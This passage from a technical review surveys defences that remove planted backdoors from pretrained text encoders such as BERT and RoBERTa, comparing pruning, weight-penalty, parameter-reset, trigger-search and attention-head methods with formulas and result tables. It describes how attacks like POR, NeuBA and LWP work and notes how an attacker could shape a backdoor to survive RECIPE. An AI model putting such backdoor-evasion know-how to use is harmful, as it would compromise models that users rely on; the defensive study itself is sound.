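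A classifier can often recognise a positive review or a sports story from a few words, but it needs more of the encoder to check a sentence's grammar or work out how two sentences relate. SST-2, HSOL and AG News are therefore weak tests of whether pruning has preserved an encoder's general abilities, and the small losses that Zhu and colleagues report on them probably understate what a platform's users would lose. Full fine-tuning might recover some of the 7 points that Nova and colleagues lost on MNLI, but Zhu and colleagues did not test a task like MNLI.

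Pruning by dormancy is also likely to lose more accuracy than pruning the same number of neurons by a better ranking. Nova and colleagues combine two rankings. One is average activation after GELU, which is essentially the dormancy score, and the other is based only on the neurons' outgoing weights. When they used each ranking alone, the activation ranking preserved accuracy less well on every task except STS-B, a test of sentence similarity.

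SQuAD would be an especially useful test for a pruned encoder because the model has to use the output vectors of all the words in the passage to mark where an answer starts and ends. The test could therefore reveal the loss of neurons that a score taken only at [CLS] misses, whereas a classifier that reads only the [CLS] vector might show little of that damage.

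## Other ways to choose and repair neurons

A dormancy score measures only how active a neuron is on clean text. Other methods measure how changing a neuron affects the model's behaviour, or alter the weights without choosing neurons. Most come from work on image classifiers and need labelled examples, which a platform cleaning an encoder does not have.

### Scores that replace dormancy

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that cause errors when slightly disturbed. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, keeping δ and ξ within a small limit, and search for the values that most increase the classification loss on clean images. Under the same limit, backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean one, and most of those mistakes assigned the attacker's label, although no image contained the trigger.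 Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor neurons, which barely activate on clean inputs but can be activated by a suitable change to their weights or bias.

To decide which neurons to remove, they give each one a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and choose the masks that minimise:

α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α)·max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

L is the classification loss on clean data, w and b are the network's weights and biases, and the maximum is over all permitted disturbances. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. The second is small only if no permitted disturbance causes many errors. The method then deletes neurons whose masks are below 0.2, with no fine-tuning afterwards.

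With 500 labelled images, the new method lowered the ASR of six attacks on ResNet-18 by an average of 96.4 points, compared with 76.3 for fine-pruning. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 for fine-pruning. The difference in ASR was largest for an attack that blends a second picture into the whole image, where fine-pruning left an ASR of 65.4 per cent and the new method left 0.5 per cent.

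A platform can't use this method before a task exists, because there is no classification loss to increase. It could increase the loss for predicting masked words instead. But the errors in Wu and Wang's networks were concentrated on one label, and an encoder whose backdoor targets a vector has no such label. A user with a finished BERT classifier and some labelled text could use the method unchanged, though the evidence for it comes from images.

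Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, define backdoor neurons causally, as those whose deletion substantially lowers the loss on triggered inputs with their correct labels. A defender without the trigger can't compute this, so their method uses a statistical sign instead. In their convolutional networks, the value a neuron computes before its activation function roughly follows a normal distribution, but in a backdoor neuron, triggered inputs form a second peak away from the clean one.

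One of their two scores is differential entropy:

h = −∫ p(z)·log p(z) dz

The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, so the defender can rescale every neuron's activations to a variance of 1 and prune the neurons with unusually low entropy. This doesn't use labels, but a backdoor neuron's activations have a second peak only if some of the inputs contain the trigger, so the defender needs the attacker's poisoned training data. A platform that had such texts for an encoder could instead compare activations with and without the trigger.

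The other score works with clean inputs, but relies on batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each neuron using a mean and variance recorded during training. If the training data included triggered examples, the record reflects both kinds of input. Zheng and colleagues measure how far it differs from the mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions:

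D = log(σ_BN/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_BN)²)/(2σ_BN²) − ½

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0 on clean inputs and 5 on triggered ones, with a variance of 1 in both cases. If a tenth of the training data contained the trigger, batch normalisation would record a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 3.25, which gives D = 0.28. A neuron that doesn't respond to the trigger would have a D of about zero. BERT has no such stored statistics because it uses layer normalisation, which computes a new mean and variance from each token's vector. Zhu and colleagues rule the method out for transformers for this reason.

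*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) finds suspicious neurons by training a copy of the model to get clean, labelled images wrong, then adding up how much each neuron's weights change. The neurons that changed most also tended to change most when the researchers made a copy forget triggered images instead. A defender can therefore rank neurons without knowing the trigger.

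The highest-ranked neurons may also matter for clean accuracy, so Lin and colleagues return to the original model and set only the most-changed weights in those neurons to zero, rather than deleting the neurons. They then fine-tune with a penalty on large gradients, because ordinary fine-tuning can partly restore the backdoor. The defender needs labelled examples equal to 5 per cent of the training set. A platform could try making an encoder worse at predicting words, but the ranking may not work in that setting. In POR, word predictions come from the masked positions and the target vector appears at [CLS], so damaging word prediction need not change the weights that produce the target vector.

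The fine-pruning baselines in these image experiments vary widely. Lin and colleagues found that fine-pruning left an ASR of 99.3 per cent for the blending attack, 57.1 per cent for BadNets, which stamps a small pattern on the picture, and 0.04 per cent for an attack with a different trigger for each image. Wu and Wang had measured 5.3 per cent for BadNets after fine-pruning, on the same dataset but with a slightly different network and fewer clean images. A new method's advantage over fine-pruning therefore depends partly on how well fine-pruning worked in that experiment.

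### RECIPE: shrinking weights during more pretraining

Zhu and colleagues designed RECIPE for the platform's situation. It needs only unlabelled text, and it replaces both the choice of neurons and their deletion with a single training loss:

L = Σ ‖Wᵢ‖ + L_PT

L_PT is the ordinary pretraining loss, which for BERT measures error in predicting masked words. The sum adds the L2 norms (the square root of the sum of squared weights) of chosen weight matrices, which for BERT are the 12 matrices W₁ that feed the intermediate neurons. All other parameters stay frozen, so training changes 28.3 million weights, about a quarter of the model.

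With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, the norm by itself would shrink every weight in a matrix by the same factor at each step:

w ← w·(1 − η/‖W‖)

The pretraining loss opposes this shrinking for weights that help predict words in ordinary text. Shrinking such a weight makes the predictions worse, which creates a gradient in the other direction, and the weight settles where the two effects balance. A weight that matters only when "≈" is present gets almost no such gradient, because the symbol rarely appears in books, so the weight keeps shrinking until training stops.

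A trigger detector can stop working long before its weights reach zero. Suppose a neuron has a frozen bias of −2 and its weights contribute 6 when the trigger is present. The input to GELU is then 4, and the output is also about 4. Halving the weights lowers the input to 1 and the output to 0.84, about a fifth of what it was. Cutting the weights to a quarter of their original size makes the output slightly negative.

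The choice of pretraining loss probably helps too. Word prediction uses the encoder's outputs at the masked positions, not at [CLS]. A weight whose only effect is to produce the target vector at [CLS] therefore doesn't improve word prediction, even if the trigger appears in the text. The drawback is that weights that affect only the ordinary [CLS] vector aren't protected from pruning either, and the user's fine-tuning has to make up for removing them.

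The table gives results for RECIPE with 20,000 book passages and, for comparison, for the heaviest pruning on SST-2. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then maximum ASR, after fine-tuning on the task.

| Encoder | RECIPE, SST-2 | RECIPE, HSOL | RECIPE, AG News | Heaviest pruning, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR, BERT | 90.61 / 15.18 | 95.35 / 6.17 | 90.54 / 10.91 | 90.17 / 63.60 |
| BadPre, BERT | 90.12 / 12.72 | 94.99 / 5.29 | 90.03 / 5.32 | 89.02 / 19.58 |
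| NeuBA, BERT | 90.12 / 12.28 | 95.51 / 5.45 | 90.20 / 6.56 | 88.91 / 65.90 |
| NeuBA, RoBERTa | 92.97 / 12.39 | 95.55 / 5.53 | 89.92 / 18.60 | 89.73 / 73.46 |

On SST-2, RECIPE beat heavy pruning on both accuracy and ASR for every encoder. For BERT on HSOL and AG News, where heavy pruning had nearly eliminated the backdoors, the two methods did about equally well. RECIPE also worked on ViT, the image transformer that resisted pruning. On cats and dogs, it lowered the maximum ASR from 100 to 13.8 per cent and kept accuracy at 94.0 per cent, 4.6 points higher than with heavy pruning.

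Repairing a clean BERT with RECIPE lowered accuracy by at most half a point on the three tasks. The same repair lowered a clean RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by 1.65 points, nearly as much as pruning a third of its neurons did. However, pruning a third of the neurons in the backdoored RoBERTa had no effect on the backdoor.

A platform might not get such good results, because it would have to choose one setting for each kind of encoder without knowing the attack. Zhu and colleagues matched the length of training to the attack, using 4 epochs for POR, 8 for BadPre and 10 for NeuBA. On clean BERT they used only the 4-epoch setting. For RoBERTa they also penalised the attention query matrices and let every parameter change. The length of training matters, since the ASR for BadPre dropped sharply only at the end of the third epoch.

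### Which part of RECIPE removes the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues separated the two halves of the loss in the BadPre encoder, then varied the weight of the penalty. These are the results on SST-2.

| Training before fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Maximum ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54 | 99.34 |
| Pretraining loss only | 91.76 | 95.49 |
| Penalty only | 82.59 | 19.85 |
| Both, penalty × 0.1 | 91.65 | 96.81 |
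| Both, penalty × 0.5 | 91.32 | 18.26 |
| Both, penalty × 1 | 90.12 | 12.72 |
| Both, penalty × 1.5 | 84.90 | 17.65 |

More pretraining on clean text hardly affected the backdoor because, as with fine-tuning, the trigger is absent from the text. The penalty alone removed most of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The classifier then misclassified 17.4 per cent of clean sentences, which would account for most of the remaining ASR.

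The penalty on its own doesn't distinguish useful weights from harmful ones, yet it damaged the backdoor far more than the classifier. This is probably because fine-tuning on clean examples can rebuild what the task needs after the weights shrink, but doesn't train the model to respond to the trigger again. So RECIPE may depend on the user's later training as well as on the pretraining loss.

Raising the penalty factor from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the maximum ASR from 97 to 18 per cent but changed accuracy by only a third of a point. A platform that measured only accuracy therefore couldn't tell whether the penalty was strong enough to work. It could choose a stronger penalty to be safe, since accuracy was still 89.8 per cent at a factor of 1.2, but a factor of 1.5 did severe damage.

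Zhu and colleagues also tried a much cruder repair, clipping every parameter in the BadPre encoder to between −1 and 1. Accuracy fell to 84.1 per cent and the maximum ASR was still 96.6 per cent, so a few unusually large parameters don't account for the backdoor.

RECIPE repairs an encoder without identifying which neurons account for the backdoor. Comparing neurons before and after the repair doesn't identify them either, since many trigger-only neurons remained when the attack no longer worked. This matters little to a platform, but it limits what researchers can learn from RECIPE's success about where a backdoor is.

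### Less text, other triggers and a prepared attacker

The method needs little text. With 1,000 passages, the maximum ASR on SST-2 was 13.1 per cent for NeuBA, 16.5 for BadPre and 23.3 for POR, and accuracy was between 90 and 91 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also tested BadPre with less text, averaging three runs for each amount. Accuracy was 89.2 per cent and the maximum ASR 14.9 per cent with 50 texts, compared with 86.2 and 22.6 per cent with five. So few texts can do little to protect useful weights, and the results move closer to those of the penalty alone, with lower accuracy but most of the backdoor still removed.

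Small differences between these results probably don't mean much, since the BadPre encoder had a lower ASR with 500 texts (12.6 per cent) than with 1,000 (16.5 per cent). The kind of text doesn't seem critical either. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the books with 20,000 web pages, the maximum ASR on SST-2 was between 12.5 and 17.7 per cent for the three BERT encoders.

Common phrases are a harder test, because books do contain them. Zhu and colleagues planted a POR backdoor with triggers such as "in the morning" and "after midnight". RECIPE cut the maximum ASR from 98.2 to 7.2 per cent on HSOL, but only from 98.0 to 23.6 per cent on SST-2. The SST-2 result is weaker than the 15.2 per cent for POR's rare words. This may be because the weights that recognise these phrases also help predict words, so the pretraining loss keeps them from shrinking. But rare words also gave 23.3 per cent with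 1,000 passages, so POR results can vary this much for other reasons.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether an attacker who expects RECIPE could prepare a backdoor to survive it. They added RECIPE's penalty while planting a POR backdoor, so that the backdoor had to work with small weights from the start. After repair, the maximum ASR was 16.9 per cent on SST-2, 6.0 per cent on HSOL and 4.5 per cent on AG News, about as low as for ordinary POR.

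That attacker anticipated the penalty but not which weights it applies to. In BERT, RECIPE leaves the attention weights, the output matrices W₂ and the embedding table unchanged. An attacker could train the backdoor to rely on those parts, or on intermediate neurons that word prediction also needs. Such a backdoor might survive better than the one tested, so the result is evidence only that RECIPE can defeat this one countermeasure.

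### Resetting parameters to their pretrained values

Some defenders have a fine-tuned model that they distrust and a clean copy of the encoder it came from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, use the difference between the two. Their method, Fine-purifying, judges single parameters and not whole neurons. If δᵢ is how far parameter i moved during fine-tuning, its score is:

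rᵢ = δᵢ² ÷ Hᵢ

Hᵢ is the curvature of the loss on clean data, meaning how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameter moves. The defender estimates it from squared gradients. The score comes from diffusion theory, which treats training as a partly random drift. Under its assumptions, a parameter's expected squared movement is proportional to the curvature of the loss on the training data, so r should be similar for most parameters after clean fine-tuning. The loss on poisoned examples has a different curvature, so training on them moves some parameters much further than expected from the curvature on clean data.

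The method converts each score into a probability pᵢ that the parameter is clean, and sets the new value to:

wᵢ = pretrained value + pᵢ·δᵢ

The defender resets suspicious parameters to their pretrained values, keeps the fine-tuned values of the rest, and then fine-tunes the model briefly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues allowed the defender only eight labelled examples per class.

The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa on two single-sentence and two sentence-pair tasks. With a trigger word, Fine-purifying reduced the average ASR for BERT from 98.7 to 31.8 per cent, while fine-pruning left it at 90.5. For RoBERTa, Fine-purifying reduced it from 98.9 to 17.6, while fine-pruning left it at 91.2. The researchers set the two methods to cause similar losses of clean accuracy, about 5 points for fine-pruning and 6 for Fine-purifying. Fine-pruning did poorly in these actual text models, although with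 so few examples there was little data for either choosing neurons or retraining.

One test of whether the score finds the right parameters used an attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding, so the altered parameters were known. The score placed 98.7 per cent of them in its top 1 per cent. But this may be an easy case. If the trigger word never occurs in the clean data, the gradients for its embedding are close to zero, and dividing by them makes r very large. A backdoor spread over weights that also process clean text would not stand out in this way.

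Fine-purifying doesn't suit NeuBA or POR, because those attacks alter the pretrained weights. When the user fine-tunes such an encoder on clean data, the changes δ contain none of the backdoor. Resetting suspicious parameters would return them to the attacker's values and could restore parts of the backdoor that fine-tuning had weakened. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that the method can't purify a model whose initial weights already contained the backdoor.

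A different clean encoder might serve as the reference. With BERT and RoBERTa models adapted to finance and law as references, the average ASR after repair was 26.5 per cent for BERT, slightly better than with the original weights, and 27.0 per cent for RoBERTa, somewhat worse. But the backdoors in these tests still came from fine-tuning. A platform could compare a suspect encoder with the official BERT, but this would be worthwhile only if the suspect encoder had valuable extra training, such as on medical text. Otherwise, the platform could just offer the official one. The comparison would also require a replacement for the labelled loss on which Hᵢ depends.

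### Searching for triggers first

More recent repair methods often search for the trigger instead of the neurons. *Patronus*, by Zhao and colleagues, needs only unlabelled text to do this for encoders. In a backdoored BERT, adding a trigger to a text makes the output differ from the original output (an average cosine similarity of 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean BERT). It also makes the outputs for different texts nearly identical (0.99, compared with 0.65). The search starts from random words and uses gradients to replace them with words that have both effects, while keeping the outputs for different candidate triggers distinct.

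Across 15 types of encoder, five rounds of this search found at least 98.9 per cent of single-token triggers and 77 to 86 per cent of triggers that were longer words. It raised no false alarms on 15 clean encoders. In backdoored encoders, only about half of the words it flagged were triggers the attacker had planted. The rest produced similar outputs by accident, so including them in the repair should do little harm.

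The repair then trains the encoder on a loss with two terms. The first moves the output for text containing a flagged word towards the output for the same text without it. The second keeps outputs for clean text close to those of a frozen copy of the encoder. This loss is almost the same as POR's training loss, except that the normal output replaces the attacker's target vector. The defender doesn't need to identify the neurons responsible for the backdoor.

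Zhao and colleagues compared this repair with several others on backdoored BERT encoders. The table gives the average ASR over the nine tasks they also used for their pruning results.

| Repair | NeuBA | POR-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 91.0% |
| Resetting the top of the encoder to random values | 35.0% | 80.7% |
| Fine-pruning | 17.7% | 45.6% |
| RECIPE | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Trigger search and retraining | 14.1% | 13.4% |
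| Clean BERT, for comparison | 11.5% | 11.5% |

RECIPE was much better than fine-pruning against POR-2 but no better against NeuBA. The NeuBA figure is less reliable, because RECIPE's published results for NeuBA and POR-1 are identical on five of the nine tasks, which suggests a copying error. The POR-2 figures don't have this problem and support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that RECIPE removes more of a backdoor than pruning does.

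Zhao and colleagues also show that RECIPE can remove less of a backdoor than Zhu and colleagues' three tasks suggested. After repair, POR-2 had an ASR of 54.5 per cent on OLID and 52.1 on SST-5, a five-label version of the film-review task. Clean BERT scored 30.9 and 25.3 on these tasks, so ordinary errors explain only about half of the remaining ASR. RECIPE also lowered accuracy on Yelp reviews by 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may not have tuned RECIPE as carefully as its inventors did, but a platform that didn't know the attack couldn't tune it carefully either.

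Trigger search looks for words to insert, so it has a clear weakness against triggers like SynGhost's, which are sentence structures that no inserted word reproduces. Zhao and colleagues argue that rewriting texts in a marked style leaves traces that other checks can catch, but those checks are a separate defence. They also tested attackers who tried to hide from the search. The most successful attackers made the outputs for different triggers more alike, but the search still found 91.7 per cent of the triggers overall.

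### Newer repairs for finished classifiers

Most other recent repairs tested on BERT start from a finished classifier. *MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) retrains it on text with words split at random points, so that "funny" becomes "fu nny", then trains the original backdoored model to copy the retrained model's attention patterns. The method needs no clean pretrained weights, and the paper reports results comparable to methods that have them, including Fine-purifying. But the defender needs 20 per cent of the labelled training data.

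Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, train a classifier to give the same prediction and a similar internal vector with and without the trigger. They learn the trigger by using a clustering method to pick out suspicious examples in the poisoned training set. The user of a NeuBA or POR encoder has no such set, because the attacker kept the poisoned text. *DUP* (2025) also combines detection with unlearning, and its experiments include BERT classifiers for reviews and news.

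Chapagain and colleagues warn that a repair can seem to succeed when the trigger has only switched to producing another label. This may happen with methods that train the model to stop giving the attacker's label on triggered text. On SST-2 with a trigger phrase, BERT repaired by one such method called 3.6 per cent of triggered negative reviews positive, compared with 11.5 per cent for their own method. But it classified only 84.9 per cent of all triggered reviews correctly, compared with 90.4 per cent for theirs. The phrase had apparently begun to make BERT label positive reviews as negative. Zhu and colleagues' maximum ASR would detect this because it takes the highest value over all labels, but a test limited to the attacker's original label would not.

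Neither Ding and colleagues nor Chapagain and colleagues compare their repairs with fine-pruning, so their results provide little evidence for or against it. *Backdoor in the Loop* does test pruning on an encoder, the search model E5. Fine-tuning alone for five epochs left F1 on triggered HotpotQA questions about as low as pruning and fine-tuning did. On TriviaQA questions, F1 after pruning and fine-tuning was 71.7 per cent without the trigger and 47.6 per cent with it. The fine-tuning used E5's own training data, so even a defender with task data gained nothing from pruning in that test.

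Another recent method removes directions from weight matrices. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons, so this could catch a backdoor spread across them. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* fine-tunes the suspect model for eight steps on 64 clean samples, treats the result as a stand-in for a clean model, and removes the directions it identifies as hijacked. The ASR fell to zero in every setting, whereas the paper calls fine-pruning "unpredictable" on the same models. These backdoors came from fine-tuning an adapter between an image encoder and a language model. A text encoder without a task would need a different loss for the eight fine-tuning steps. Masked-word prediction is the obvious candidate, but it may not work, because several epochs of it barely changed the BadPre backdoor in RECIPE's ablation.

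## Attention heads as part of the backdoor

Only attention moves information between tokens, so pruning intermediate neurons may miss the part of a backdoor that carries the trigger's signal to [CLS].

Each attention head adds a vector to the [CLS] position:

o = Σ aⱼ·W_O·vⱼ

Here aⱼ is the share of attention that [CLS] gives to token j, and the shares sum to 1. The head computes the value vector vⱼ from token j's current vector, and W_O is the head's part of the sublayer's output matrix. Once heads have moved information from the trigger to [CLS], feed-forward neurons there can amplify it. A backdoor could therefore depend mainly on heads that add a large vector to [CLS], or on neurons that amplify a small one.

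Attention also matters when the classifier doesn't read [CLS]. Shen and colleagues trained a POR encoder to alter the outputs of all tokens, then fine-tuned it to find names in text. The trigger "cf" cut accuracy on the names from 98.47 per cent to zero. The names were at different positions from the trigger, so attention must have carried its effect to them.

### Attention in the POR encoder

Shen and colleagues' embedding swap traced POR's target vector to the 12 layers and showed that the attacker's embeddings had almost no effect by themselves. On 200 triggered texts, the output of a model with the backdoored embedding table and clean layers had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to that of a fully clean model.

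For the input "I love the uw movie", the backdoored model's [CLS] token attended strongly to "u" in layers 7 to 12. The clean model's [CLS] token attended mostly to itself in the first four layers, had no strong focus after that, and gave both pieces of "uw" very little weight throughout.

Shen and colleagues call the piece that [CLS] attends to the "star", and nearby pieces that strengthen it "planets". In "uw", the star is "u", which has no effect without its planet "##w". Pieces that make no difference are "comets".

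To see how planets might help, Shen and colleagues looked at "Don Quixote", which BERT splits into four pieces. In layer 11 of the backdoored model, the four pieces had similar vectors, and the [CLS] vector was more similar to them than to those of the other words. The clean model showed no such pattern. They believe that the planets make the star more similar to [CLS], which then attends to it more. But the attention could instead have caused the similarity, because if [CLS] had already been taking in information from the star for several layers, that alone would make their vectors more alike.

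The pattern also appears in attacks other than POR. In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) found high attention to triggers across several task-agnostic attacks, in both RoBERTa and BERT. They illustrate it with the sentence "I love the cf movie" and note that it varies with the layer and the text.

### What attention maps can and cannot prove

An attention map shows the weights aⱼ but not the vectors they multiply. Suppose [CLS] gives a trigger 60 per cent of its attention, and the trigger's vector W_O·vⱼ has length 0.1. The trigger then adds a vector of length 0.06, while another word with 10 per cent of the attention and a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2, more than three times as long. A map also can't show which token the information originally came from, because by layer 7 the vector at "u" already contains information from other tokens.

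An attention map can show that a trigger changes where [CLS] attends, and in which layers, but not that this change causes the wrong label. In a generative model, for example, Antoun and colleagues' attention feature detected the trigger perfectly but had no control over the output.

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, partly address this by multiplying the attention each token receives by how sensitive the predicted label's score is to that token's embedding. They report that triggers dominate both measures in backdoored encoders. This is better evidence that the trigger matters to the prediction, but it doesn't identify the heads responsible. To identify them, researchers have to change the heads and observe the effect, as *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) does in generative models by patching activations.

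Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on BERT sentiment classifiers in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*. Their backdoors were not task-agnostic, since the attacker poisoned the encoder and classifier together and chose the target label. The researchers first looked for heads in which most tokens in a sentence attend mainly to one token. When a trigger was present, the tokens in many of these heads attended mainly to the trigger instead, which the researchers call attention focus drifting. On IMDB film reviews, 86 per cent of backdoored models had at least one drifting head that normally focused on punctuation or a special token, compared with 1 per cent of clean models.

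They then used the known triggers to find the drifting heads and removed them. A model with 96 heads had roughly 25 of these on average, assuming no head counts under two types. Accuracy on triggered text rose by 22 to 32 percentage points on the four datasets. The attacks had succeeded 97 to 100 per cent of the time before the removal, so most triggered texts probably still got the wrong label. The heads in the last three layers had the largest effect.

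This is causal evidence that the heads contribute, but it's hard to say how much. When Lyu and colleagues removed a head, they also set the matching part of the residual connection to zero. That probably deleted some information from earlier layers, so the gain may not be due to the heads alone. On the other hand, they didn't retrain the models, so some of the remaining errors could come from damage caused by the pruning.

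### How PURE chooses and repairs heads

A defender without the trigger can't see which heads drift. *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning* (Zhao, Xu and Yuan, 2024) proposes PURE, which needs only clean, labelled text from the user's task. Its pruning rule resembles that of fine-pruning, but it measures how evenly a head spreads its attention instead of how active a neuron is.

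For a text of n tokens, the variance of a head's [CLS] attention is:

Var = Σ (aⱼ − 1/n)² ÷ (n − 1)

The variance is zero when [CLS] attends equally to every token, and 1/n when all its attention goes to one token. A pilot experiment used n = 256, so the maximum was about 0.0039. One head in the last layer scored below 0.0005 on clean reviews and above 0.0035 on reviews with a trigger. Zhao, Xu and Yuan saw similar jumps in other heads and concluded that low variance on clean text could identify the heads a backdoor uses.

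PURE has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the suspect encoder on the task and compute each head's average variance on clean validation text.
2. Remove the head with the lowest variance, check validation accuracy, and repeat until accuracy falls below 85 per cent.
3. Go back to the original encoder and remove the same heads from it.
4. Fine-tune this pruned encoder with a penalty on concentrated [CLS] attention.

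The loss in the last step is:

L = L_task + μ·Σ λₗ·‖a‖₂

The sum covers the remaining heads, and ‖a‖₂ is the L2 norm of a head's [CLS] attention weights. The factor μ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Each layer has its own factor λₗ, which is larger when the layer's remaining heads have low variance.

The penalty is there because pruning misses some heads. In one example, a head focused on "bad" in the clean sentence and on the trigger "bb" in the poisoned one. Its attention was concentrated in both cases, so low variance would not identify it.

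The variance and the norm measure nearly the same thing, since ‖a‖² = (n − 1)·Var + 1/n. So PURE removes heads with evenly spread attention, then trains the others to spread theirs more evenly. The two steps make sense together if the penalty reduces a head's general ability to focus on one token, for example by shrinking the weights that produce attention scores. But the training text contains no triggers, so a head could also learn to spread its attention on ordinary text and still focus sharply on a trigger.

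### What pruning and the penalty each contribute

Zhao, Xu and Yuan tested five task-specific attacks on BERT, all of which tie the trigger to the label "positive". BadNets, RIPPLe and LWP use rare words as triggers, and LWP plants the backdoor in every layer to help it survive fine-tuning. HiddenKiller uses a sentence structure, and StyleBkd rewrites text in the style of the Bible. The researchers then fine-tuned each encoder on SST-2, as a user would.

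The table gives the ASR for the label "positive" in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Data used to plant it | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Penalty only | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | IMDB | 83.18 | 34.91 | 9.72 | 9.53 |
| BadNets | Yelp | 98.97 | 52.94 | 10.33 | 9.53 |
| BadNets | SST-2 | 100.00 | 46.45 | 14.25 | 14.63 |
| RIPPLe | IMDB | 97.38 | 57.48 | 11.36 | 11.92 |
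| RIPPLe | Yelp | 100.00 | 15.51 | 11.16 | 11.63 |
| RIPPLe | SST-2 | 99.95 | 25.70 | 11.35 | 10.47 |
| LWP | IMDB | 98.27 | 21.07 | 83.55 | 14.57 |
| LWP | Yelp | 99.77 | 61.82 | 53.51 | 16.87 |
| LWP | SST-2 | 100.00 | 97.76 | 100.00 | 71.07 |
| HiddenKiller | SST-2 | 41.73 | 35.56 | 40.05 | 34.53 |
| StyleBkd | SST-2 | 35.37 | 27.43 | 34.02 | 29.53 |

PURE reduced the success rate of eight of the nine rare-word attacks to between 9.5 and 16.9 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for a clean BERT. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.8 points across the eleven cases. The ninth rare-word attack, LWP using the user's own dataset, still succeeded 71 per cent of the time. After PURE, the same attack succeeded 57.8 per cent of the time in RoBERTa and 76.2 per cent in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

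Against BadNets and RIPPLe, the penalty accounted for almost all of the reduction in ASR. Adding pruning changed the ASR by less than one point in all six cases. Pruning alone left an average ASR of 46 per cent over the nine rare-word tests, and its results varied widely. For BadNets planted with IMDB, the standard deviation over five runs was 35 points, as large as the average of those runs.

The reason to keep the pruning step is its effect against LWP. When the attacker used IMDB to plant the LWP backdoor, the penalty alone left an ASR of 83.6 per cent and lowered accuracy to 86.4 per cent. Zhao, Xu and Yuan attribute such losses of accuracy to the low-variance heads that pruning would have removed, which they say strengthen the penalty and force too much attention to be uniform. Pruning and the penalty together gave an ASR of 14.6 per cent and an accuracy of 90.7 per cent.

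PURE seems to have weakened the HiddenKiller and StyleBkd backdoors considerably, although the results look poor because even a clean BERT misclassifies many rewritten sentences. After ordinary fine-tuning, the clean model's ASR was 25.5 per cent on HiddenKiller's sentences and 17.8 per cent on StyleBkd's. After PURE, these figures were 30.3 and 23.2 per cent, which suggests that PURE also made the classifier somewhat worse at handling rewritten text in general. The gap in ASR between the backdoored model and a clean model given the same treatment was 16 points for HiddenKiller and 18 for StyleBkd after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 4 and 6 points after PURE.

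### An attention penalty against task-agnostic backdoors

PURE has some of the same practical limits as fine-pruning. A platform couldn't use PURE's stopping rule before a task exists, and the 85 per cent limit suits a task like SST-2 but not one on which a good classifier scores 80 per cent. A user with a POR or NeuBA encoder could run PURE unchanged, though Zhao, Xu and Yuan didn't test this.

Kim and colleagues tested a similar attention penalty against POR, NeuBA, BadPre and UOR. In their method, Obliviate, the user freezes the encoder and trains only a small set of added parameters. The loss penalises the norm of [CLS] attention and rewards large weights in the added parameters, to make them more influential than the backdoored ones. The user picks the strongest settings that lower validation accuracy by no more than 2 per cent, so choosing them doesn't require the trigger.

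With RoBERTa, POR and one common type of added layer, the ASR fell from 100 to 5.2 per cent on SST-2, and to about 2 per cent on AG News and HSOL. Accuracy on SST-2 fell by 1.2 points. These ASRs aren't comparable with PURE's. Kim and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of six triggers works, but only on texts that a benign model classifies correctly, so ordinary errors don't inflate the figure.

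This is the most direct evidence that reducing attention to triggers can help against task-agnostic backdoors. However, the results come from both parts of the loss together, and Obliviate doesn't remove any heads.

### Six ways to choose heads

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways of pruning attention heads. Despite its title, the paper tests only BERT on SST-2, with HiddenKiller and StyleBkd as the attacks, neither of which is task-agnostic. The table gives the ASR with its standard deviation. The first three rows are the comparison methods.

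| Method | How it works | HiddenKiller | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Removes no heads | 41.73 ± 3.97 | 35.37 ± 2.05 |
| Higher learning rate | Removes no heads | 33.35 ± 3.86 | 28.22 ± 3.82 |
| PURE | Low variance, then attention penalty | 34.53 ± 0.91 | 29.53 ± 2.16 |
| Gradient | Removes heads whose key weights have the smallest loss gradients | 31.71 ± 0.85 | 30.29 ± 1.36 |
| Layer variance | Removes low-variance heads, from 20% in early layers to 80% in late ones | 37.35 ± 0.78 | 33.01 ± 2.39 |
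| Gradient with sparsity | Adds L1 and L2 penalties on weights to the gradient method | 33.62 ± 1.90 | 31.56 ± 2.85 |
| Random ensemble | Removes random heads to make several models | 37.54 ± 2.50 | 32.31 ± 4.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | Removes the lowest-variance head, or sometimes a random one | 35.54 ± 1.99 | 28.11 ± 1.52 |
| Bayesian | Removes heads with the lowest uncertainty when parts of the model are randomly switched off | 37.37 ± 1.37 | 29.52 ± 1.25 |

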